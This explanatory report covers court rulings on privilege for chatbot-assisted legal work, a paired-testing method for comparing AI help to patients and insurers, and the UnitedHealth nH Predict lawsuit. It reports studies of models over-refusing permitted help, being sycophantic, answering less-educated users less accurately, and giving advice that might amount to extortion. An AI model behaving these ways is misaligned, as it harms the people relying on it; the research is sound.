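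Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A client who shows them to an outsider usually loses the privilege. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes, drafts and plans. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) applies it to documents prepared "by or for" a party, so the author doesn't have to be a lawyer. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than the privilege, because showing the material to an outsider normally ends the protection only if the outsider is an opponent or is likely to pass the material to one.

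On February 10, 2026, judges in two federal courts issued opposite rulings on whether these protections cover work done with a chatbot.

Bradley Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defenses. He had lawyers, but they had not suggested this. He included some of what they had told him and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 of these documents.

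In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff allowed prosecutors to read reports that Heppner had prepared using Claude. He held that the claim of attorney-client privilege failed simply because Claude is not an attorney. He also found that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can. Rakoff also denied work-product protection, because the lawyers had neither prepared the reports nor asked for them, and the reports did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

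That last holding surprised some specialists, including one at McGuireWoods (*Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues*, 2026). Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* points out that the same rule would deny protection to a client's own handwritten notes, so the holding isn't really about AI. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against concluding that using AI in a legal matter always gives up privilege.

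Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts that her relationship with her lawyers broke down, leaving her without a lawyer. She then used ChatGPT as a drafting tool, and Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI in the lawsuit.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the company's request in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). He found that the request came too late but also considered its merits. He held that a self-represented litigant can claim work-product protection, and that Warner had not lost it by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and she had disclosed nothing to an opponent. He told Gilbarco that its preoccupation with her use of AI "needs to abate." He also let the company withhold two internal investigation reports from her, so both sides kept their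 preparation private. The National Law Review dates this decision to February 17, the day of Rakoff's written opinion, but Patti's order is dated February 10.

The simplest explanation for the different results is that Heppner had lawyers and Warner did not. Heppner's case was also criminal and Warner's civil, but Rakoff's reasoning is not limited to criminal cases. He expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil decision from his own district, in which a magistrate judge protected a party's material without proof that a lawyer directed the work. Someone with a lawyer in a New York federal civil case therefore can't safely assume that chats with a consumer chatbot are protected.

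### Later rulings and confidential documents

In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Morgan represented himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer. On March 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell sided with Patti on work product but also restricted which AI tools the parties could use. She reasoned that a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate, so the litigant's work should get the same protection as a lawyer's notes. She did not accept that a chatbot provider's ability to collect data ends all expectation of privacy, since nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems.

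But she also ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used on documents that V2X had marked confidential. From then on, neither side could put such documents into an AI system unless the contract barred the provider from storing or using them to train its model, and from passing them to anyone else except where the service required it. The contract also had to require the provider to delete the documents on request.

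Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that these conditions rule out most, if not all, of the free and cheap mainstream tools, and that this "disadvantages pro se litigants." Enterprise accounts that meet the conditions may be available only to organizations, or cost more than an individual is likely to pay. In a footnote, she asked how people who cannot afford better AI will keep up with large firms.

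This is among the clearest examples of an access gap that comes from the law, since it exists even if ChatGPT refuses none of Morgan's requests. He may use ChatGPT to research the law, plan his questions or draft a motion, but not to read the confidential files. V2X's lawyers may use AI to read them if they have the right contract. These files can be important evidence in discrimination cases because they may show how the employer treated other workers. How much help Morgan loses depends partly on which of its documents V2X marks confidential, and Dominguez Braswell warned the parties not to mark too many.

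In October 2025 the court in Warner's case imposed an even stricter rule, barring the uploading of confidential documents to any AI platform (Berman, 2025, *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*). The ban at least treats consumer and enterprise products alike, though a company with a large legal team can more easily review the documents without AI.

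*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two state court rulings from June on whether opponents in a lawsuit can obtain ChatGPT conversations. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the Texas Business Court protected the conversations of a company that had lawyers. It relied on a Texas rule that, like the federal one, covers material prepared "by or for a party." The company still had to hand over pages that were not work product and identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York trial judge blocked the plaintiffs' subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's entire ChatGPT account.

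Lee and colleagues go too far when they call *Heppner* the lone outlier and say that all four civil decisions distinguish it because the gap between client and lawyer does not exist in ordinary civil litigation. Patti's order does not mention *Heppner*, and many people in civil cases consult a chatbot without telling their lawyers. All five decisions come from trial-level courts, so other judges are free to disagree.

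### What the rulings mean for four kinds of user

*A person who has a lawyer but uses a consumer chatbot alone* has the weakest position. Attorney-client privilege probably doesn't apply, because no attorney is in the conversation, and sending the chat to a lawyer later doesn't fix that. Work-product protection is uncertain. Rakoff would deny it, while the Texas decision suggests that some state courts would grant it. Asking the lawyer first is a precaution, but Rakoff said only that a lawyer's direction might "arguably" have changed the analysis.

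*A self-represented litigant* is better off. *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* all protect AI-assisted preparation, and Lee and colleagues found no civil decision the other way. The protection covers only material prepared for litigation, so it is less clear when it begins. A patient who pastes a denial letter into ChatGPT on the day it arrives may only want to understand it. If she sues a year later, the insurer could argue that this conversation was not preparation for a lawsuit, and none of these rulings addresses that argument. Protection for a litigant's own thinking also does not give her permission to upload her opponent's confidential documents.

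*A company's lawyer using an enterprise system* has the strongest claim. Lawyers' notes and drafts are the traditional core of work product, and an enterprise contract can forbid the training and disclosure that troubled Rakoff. None of the five decisions dealt with this situation, so the protection is likely but not established. It also has limits. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a federal ruling on an expert witness whose team used AI prompts to pick the documents she reviewed and kept no complete record of the prompts. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so they had to be disclosed.

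*Company staff who act without a lawyer* may have little more protection than Heppner did. Suppose an insurance adjuster asks a chatbot whether a denial would survive in court. An enterprise contract might keep the conversation confidential, but the adjuster would still be acting without a lawyer. Companies worried about this before the rulings. Baker Botts' *Your AI Conversations May Not Be Privileged* describes a 2024 survey of in-house lawyers in which 49% picked generative AI as the type of AI tool most likely to compromise privilege.

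Staff might still claim work-product protection for material they prepared for a lawsuit, but not for routine business records. Patti protected Gilbarco's investigation reports only after finding that the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. An AI summary that an insurer uses to decide whether to pay a claim looks like ordinary business, so a patient who sues might be able to obtain it. The summary could show that the AI had left out something important, such as the wound missing from UnitedHealthcare's denial notice to Judith Sullivan.

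### Are these limits worth their cost?

The best argument for licensing limits is that people without training often can't tell good legal advice from bad. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, says AI can produce work that looks convincing even when it is factually wrong. Courts have penalized self-represented litigants for such mistakes. A Missouri appeals court ordered one to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal with invented cases, and another in Michigan was fined $2,900. If Nippon Life's account is right, Dela Torre gave up correct advice from a lawyer for worse advice from ChatGPT.

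Opponents also bear costs, because they may have to pay a lawyer to answer a motion that a chatbot can draft in minutes. Nippon Life puts its own costs at about $300,000, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that other companies may have to defend against more frivolous or defective lawsuits.

Critics of the limits can reply that many users have no lawyer. Self-represented litigants brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, Pierga reports, and they must follow the same rules as lawyers. Perlin thinks that, on balance, AI gives access to the legal system to people who would otherwise have no effective access. Courts can also punish bad filings without cutting off the AI help that produced good ones. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to sanction a self-represented man suspected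 of citing invented cases and instead reminded such litigants that accuracy matters.

The costs to opponents seem a poor reason for a general ban on AI legal help. Judges can reject frivolous motions and penalize the people who file them, whereas a ban would also stop sound motions. False advice is a better reason for regulation, but it is a stronger argument for holding providers accountable to the users they mislead than for denying everyone help. Denying help would also mostly hurt people without lawyers, because a company can have a licensed lawyer do its legal work with AI.

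The confidentiality rules are harder to judge. Rakoff read privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from the court, and he noted that privileges have traditionally depended on a trusting human relationship. The restrictions on uploads also protect other people. An employer's confidential files can include the medical and personnel records of workers who have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and letting Morgan upload them to any chatbot would have put those workers' privacy at risk. But the safeguards in Dominguez Braswell's order are contract terms, and a provider could offer them to individuals at a price they can afford. If one did, Morgan could use AI to read the same files as V2X's lawyers without any change in the law.

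## Testing whether the two sides get different help from AI

A model may refuse a request that the usage policy permits, or give an answer too cautious to be useful. Testing whether this happens more to patients than to insurers requires sending requests from both sides of the same disputes and comparing the answers.

### How to run a paired test

The tester collects the medical record and insurance policy for each of several closed disputes, such as one over an insurer's decision to stop paying for a nursing-home stay. For each dispute, the tester asks the AI to draft the insurer's denial and, in a separate request, the patient's appeal. Both requests include the same documents, except that the appeal request also includes the denial notice. Institutions usually have better records in real life, but the tester gives both sides the same records so that nobody mistakes that advantage for a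 difference in the AI's help.

The tester then writes two versions of each request, one in lay wording and one in professional wording. A daughter might write "they're stopping mom's rehab friday and she can't walk, help me fight it." A hospital's appeals specialist would name the coverage rule and ask for an argument on medical necessity. The facts have to be the same in both versions, or the test will measure missing information as well as wording.

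Every version goes to both a consumer deployment and a business deployment, even in combinations that are rare in practice, such as an insurer's denial drafted in a consumer app. These combinations help separate the effect of the deployment from the effect of the task. If the consumer deployment wrote worse appeals than the business deployment wrote denials, appeals might be harder to write. If the consumer deployment did worse than the business deployment on the same appeal, the deployment is the likely cause. A deployment that readily drafted denials but refused appeals would favor institutions no matter who used it. With two sides, two wordings and two deployments, each dispute produces eight answers.

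Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, took precautions worth copying. They opened new accounts, kept to one subscription plan per provider, turned off memory and chat history, and started each question in a fresh chat. They sent matched prompts within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not affect only one group. They asked each question five times, because a model's answer to the same question may vary. Before grading, they reduced the answers to plain text, which in a paired test would also help hide from the graders which product gave each answer.

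Graders with experience of such disputes then score four things separately:

- *Refusal*: whether the model declined all of the request, part of it or none.
- *Hedging*: how many disclaimers and suggestions to see a professional the answer contains.
- *Accuracy*: whether the facts, deadlines and citations are right.
- *Usefulness*: whether the letter makes the points that matter, such as a wound that needs a new dressing every day, and how much editing it needs before someone could send it.

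Graders will inevitably see whether a letter is a denial or an appeal, but they should not know which product generated it or how the user worded the request.

The number of disputes depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the business product refuses 10% of requests, and the tester wants to notice if the consumer app refuses 20%. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For two independent groups, the number of requests needed in each is:

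n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.80)] ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

So each group needs about 200 requests, all from different disputes. Forty requests sent five times each don't count as 200, because repeated answers to the same request tend to be similar. Sending the same disputes to both products usually allows a somewhat smaller sample, because the answers can be compared within each dispute.

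Eight versions of 200 disputes would produce 1,600 answers, a lot for lawyers and nurses to read, so a model could do some of the grading. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify answers as helping, deflecting or refusing, without telling it which model wrote them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its classifications and almost always agreed, but they agreed with it much less on whether an answer had seriously considered the user's reasons. Automated grading therefore seems good enough for identifying refusals, but people should judge usefulness.

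### Refusals and disclaimers

Models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions to four models in nine languages and collected 3,600 answers from each. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. An answer counted as a refusal only if the model declined outright and offered nothing of substance, so vague answers counted as help. At such low rates, 200 requests per group would be too few to compare refusals. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% would take about 4,700 requests per group, so a test of medical requests should concentrate on the quality of the answers.

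Medical disclaimers have also become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from common internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, though the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor, so models may be more cautious than these numbers suggest.

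*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on legal requests. The study tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 on situations from 65 court cases about the unauthorized practice of law. In one, a couple behind on their mortgage asks which documents to file in court, then asks the chatbot to write them, then asks which legal authorities to cite. A model labeled 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as containing the kind of advice courts reserve for lawyers. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and was higher for newer models. The other responses were not necessarily refusals, because general legal information did not count as such advice.

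Escher and colleagues present this as a problem because chatbots are doing lawyers' work without a license. But the same results show that people representing themselves in court can often get specific legal help from popular chatbots. The researchers also report that newer models refer users to lawyers less often. The evidence for this trend is weaker than their summary implies (p = 0.077), and chatbots still recommended outside help in 81% of responses.

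Four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations and found much of the advice incomplete, misleading and at times dangerous. One chatbot suggested threatening to file a complaint with the Department of Insurance, which an attorney warned might count as extortion. A company's lawyer would probably catch that problem. Even if chatbots refuse fewer requests, the two sides may therefore still differ in how well they can use the answers.

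Models still often refuse to help when someone wants to get around a rule rather than challenge it. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 such requests, involving rules from governments, landlords, employers, creditors, insurers and others. Most of the requests were about rules that were unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied. The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests about these bad rules. They still failed 59.6% of the time when helping required no dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58%, but it also helped people evade a third of the good rules.

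These figures don't show that chatbots refuse to help with appeals, because Pattison and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to draft a complaint or consult a lawyer. They also counted an answer that sent the user to legal channels as a failure to help, though a patient who wanted to appeal might have welcomed it. The results are more relevant to people with no appeal left, a situation the dataset does cover. Even for them, the study does not show whether chatbots favor institutions, because it did not test matching requests from the institution's side.

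Refusal rates depend heavily on which prompts researchers choose. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models failed to comply with 47% of requests for specialized advice, roughly a hundred times the highest overall rate in *HealMed*. But the prompts in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* fall into categories of harm, including violent crimes, and models complied with only 21% of them overall. A paired test should use requests that insurers and patients really make.

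### The same model through an app and an API

Individuals mostly use a chat app. Companies can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the app and the API. All seven were more accurate through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

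This result does not prove that companies get better AI. The ChatGPT accounts in the study were Enterprise accounts, so a business product also scored below the API. An insurer whose staff type into ChatGPT Enterprise might do no better than a patient using the ordinary app, while an insurer that builds a model into its claims software might do slightly better than both. The questions were also standard test items, such as grade-school math problems, and a difference of a few points on those may not carry over to drafting letters. A paired test could check this, but it would need about 1,000 requests in each group to detect a difference between 90% and 93.4% accuracy.

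The cause of the gap is unclear. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' standing instructions to their API requests, and the accuracy gap barely changed. They also could not confirm that each app ran exactly the same model as the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that moderation is stricter in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apps than in their APIs, but that evidence concerns sensitive prompts such as hate speech, not insurance or benefits.

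A more worrying difference for people in disputes is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, Wang and colleagues described a personal conflict from each side in turn and counted how often the model agreed with the narrator. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* also found more sycophancy in the apps for three of four models. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, where it scored 43.0% on one measure, compared with 82.3% through the API. The answer that Graciela Dela Torre allegedly got from ChatGPT about her lawyer may be an example of sycophancy. A paired test should therefore include some hopeless appeals and check whether the model identifies them as weak.

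### Differences between users

Two people can get different answers from the same product because of how they describe themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each with a short biography of the supposed user. All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals.

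These are old models, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies, most of them AI-written, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. Few patients give a chatbot their biography. But a chatbot can infer some of the same personal details from spelling and grammar, so the lay wording in a paired test should come from letters that real people wrote, including people who are not fluent in English.

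Official wording can also make a model less helpful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models, which an organization can run on its own computers, on 1,652 passages from Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. When the request began with a reference to the supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B refused 69.0% of the English passages, compared with 18.8% without it. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way. An agency that chose its model poorly could get more refusals than the people it decides about.

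The details users provide also affect the help they get. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 21 of 23 chatbots gave specific legal advice more often when the user named their state, typically by about 4 percentage points. Leaving out an important fact could do much more harm. A personal injury attorney in the audit noted that some chatbots never asked car-accident victims about neurological injuries. In the attorney's experience, laypeople "just focus on broken bones" and don't mention other injuries unless asked. Stronger models also accepted the user's view of the problem. Asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that a lawyer would first find out whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house.

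Escher and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so their audit can't show how often real users leave out important facts. Measuring that takes a trial with people. The tester gives laypeople a denial and its file and lets them write an appeal with a chatbot, and also gives the chatbot alone the whole file and a standard request. If the chatbot alone writes the better appeal, the model is capable enough, and people are getting less help because of how they use it. A third group working without AI would show whether the chatbot helped people at all.

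### Bargaining between unequal agents

So far, each side has used AI to write to a human reader. When both sides use AI agents to bargain, a difference in the agents' strength can affect the result directly. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes this shift from people competing to their agents competing as a new source of inequality. Two experiments have measured the effect in buying and selling.

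In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. They paired DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with weaker models and compared the results with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent took in about 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. These percentages come from total payments on 39 deals, so the most expensive items probably dominate them.

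Some of the losses came from plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine models, exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Other agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. In settlement talks, a claimant's agent could similarly disclose the lowest sum the claimant would accept.

For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. Agents then negotiated for them without further human input. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

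People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out that some of them sensed a difference. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys to find an access gap, since a patient with a weak chatbot may be quite happy with the appeal it wrote.

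Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, so in this market the choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that prompting had an effect.

Settling a lawsuit is similar to this kind of bargaining, though the sums are larger and the parties far less friendly. An insurance appeal is much less similar, because a reviewer decides it based on the policy and the medical record. The percentages above therefore don't estimate how much patients lose.

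### Separating four causes of a gap

None of these studies compares the help that the two sides of a real dispute get. They test consumers' requests, two routes to the same model, or agents trading goods, so they don't show whether insurers get better answers than the patients who appeal against them.

If a paired test found a gap, the next step would be to find the cause. Restriction, price, model strength and the user's skill can all make one side's letters worse, but each needs a different remedy. The tester can separate them by changing one at a time.

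| Possible cause | What the tester changes | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | The provider's safeguards or the customer's permissions, with the same model and the same request | Refusals and hedging fall when the restriction goes. |
| **Price** | The person's subscription, from free to paid | The gap shrinks once the person pays. |
| **Model strength** | The model, under the same rules and with the same request | The weaker model makes more errors and misses more key facts on both denials and appeals, without necessarily refusing more. |
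| **User's skill** | The person using the product, from a layperson to a professional | The professional gets a much better letter from the same product. |

Restriction is the hardest of these to isolate, because outsiders usually can't switch off a provider's safeguards. They would need the provider's cooperation, or a customer whose contract lifts the restriction. Price and model strength overlap, since paying more usually buys a stronger model. If the person could buy the model that the institution uses, price is the obstacle. If the provider sells that model only to selected organizations, a subsidy for patients wouldn't help.

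These causes are easy to confuse, as one result from Escher and colleagues shows. They found that Claude Fable 5 gave specific legal advice more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, by 35.6 percentage points. They connect this to a change in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. In the 2023 version, Anthropic told the model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. It dropped that instruction in January 2026, between the releases of the two models.

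Restriction may well be part of the explanation, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model. When the researchers chose their models in July 2026, Fable 5 was the top model for paying users and Haiku 4.5 was the default for free users. To isolate the effect of the constitution, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the old instruction. Whatever the cause, a self-represented litigant on the free plan could have got the more forthcoming model by paying for a subscription.

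## Tracing how an insurer's algorithm leads to a denied claim

Software can influence a denial at five points between a patient's request and the insurer's letter. At intake, it can pull the diagnosis, treatment and dates from the request. It can match those details against the plan's rules, such as a list of the diagnoses for which the plan covers a test. It can forecast how much care the patient will need. It can affect which cases reach a human reviewer, when they arrive, and what the reviewer sees on screen. Finally, it can draft the letter telling the patient the decision.

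Mistakes at one step carry over to the next. A doctor may make the final decision after software has selected the case, the timing and the facts she sees.

### How UnitedHealth describes the path

nH Predict is the best-documented example because a lawsuit has made UnitedHealth describe how its staff use it. The fullest account is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed to avoid handing over more documents. It gives the company's side, supported by sworn statements from its staff.

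naviHealth began reviewing nursing-home care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. Staff enter details about a patient, such as age, living situation and physical function, and nH Predict compares them with about 6 million past cases, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No*. UnitedHealth says the tool estimates the length of the stay, how much therapy the patient will get, how far she is likely to recover, her risk of going back to the hospital, and the help she will need afterwards.

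These are forecasts of what usually happens to similar patients, which may differ from what this patient needs. If some of the earlier patients went home because their insurers stopped paying, the forecast could treat their short stays as normal.

About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, follow patients already in nursing homes. They can approve more days, but only a physician can deny coverage. Coordinators who can't tell whether care is still medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 physicians who serve as medical directors. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's records without relying on nH Predict.

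Even on this account, the forecast can affect who loses coverage and when. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies. Each check ends in an approval or a referral to a medical director, so an earlier check can lead to an earlier denial. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool forecasts 16 days for one and 30 for the other. The first may face a review two weeks sooner, and a physician could then end her coverage without ever seeing the forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the final schedule.

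The company also says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that some did before then.

The nursing home then gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, whose content Medicare regulates. Only patients who appeal get a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, so a family that accepts the first notice never sees the fuller explanation.

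### What the plaintiffs allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the insurance industry's practices.

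Lokken's estate and one other estate sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), they accused the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals." More patients and families joined in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

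The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth made staff follow the forecasts or lose their jobs, whatever the treating doctor recommended. They also allege that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial. Few claims reached the last stages of appeal, and the plaintiffs allege that the company paid those so that no patient could get a final ruling to take to court. Ken Drost's insurer also agreed to pay just before a hearing, though one case doesn't establish a policy.

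Potter, citing reporting by the health news site STAT, says internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their projected length. If managers applied the target to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could offset a long stay with a short one, but if they applied it to each patient, almost nobody could stay longer than forecast.

A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) rejects the allegations about nH Predict, staff discipline and repeated denials. It admits that Lokken's records show a fractured leg and ankle, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial.

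### The claims that survived

Judge John Tunheim decided in February 2025 which parts of the lawsuit could go ahead. At that stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) contains no finding that UnitedHealth did what they allege.

Medicare patients must normally finish four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them partly because patients had allegedly suffered harm, including death, that later payment could not repair. He also reasoned that finishing the process would be virtually impossible if, as alleged, UnitedHealth issued new denials after each successful appeal and paid off the last few patients still appealing.

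He then dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith, unjust enrichment and violations of three states' laws, because federal Medicare law overrides them. To decide whether a denial or the use of nH Predict was reasonable, he would have had to apply state standards to something Medicare already regulates.

The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

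The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and it may never establish whether those decisions were right. UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were, depending on whether physicians really made the denials.

### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to start with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on March 9, 2026, she ruled on seven categories of evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

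| Category | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Policies on care after a hospital stay** | Nursing-home policies and staff training since 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict | Documents on rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where it says it doesn't use the tool, and on compliance with general medical standards |
| **B. Development of nH Predict** | How it works, its goals, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who built it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
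| **C. Purchase of naviHealth and finances** | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| **D. Investigations** | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| **E. Staff incentives** | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
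| **F. Oversight of AI** | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |
| **G. Staff behind the notices** | Names and contact details of those involved in decisions on 300 patients, and names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of thousands of other staff |

Categories A and E probably matter most to the contract claims. Training materials and disciplinary records could show whether staff had to follow the forecast. Because of the limit on B, the plaintiffs' experts can't rerun the model or check it against its own data, but internal studies of its accuracy would fall under A.

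Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that she later allowed an extra month, after the company cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years.

### The timetable and the dispute over premiums

The plaintiffs still need a judge to certify the class so they can sue for all the affected members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Amended Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) set a September 2026 deadline for their certification motion. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to December 31, with UnitedHealth's reply due on March 4, 2027 and the case ready for trial around December 6, 2027. At a hearing on September 1, recorded in a *Minute Entry* (2026), she gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to present their experts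 and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines, so the December deadline may have moved again.

At the same hearing, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defense it had requested in *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), without deciding whether the defense is valid. It could greatly reduce what the company would have to pay. Under the "filed rate doctrine," customers generally can't recover damages for a price that a regulator has reviewed. This matters because the plaintiffs are seeking more than the cost of the care they lost. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that every member of the class overpaid for a plan that promised decisions by clinicians, and that the doctrine should not protect a practice UnitedHealth never disclosed to the regulator.

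Three of the people who were suing in their own names in April 2024 have died before the case was decided, and their estates have taken over. The latest was William Hull, whose executors asked in July 2026 to replace him (*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).
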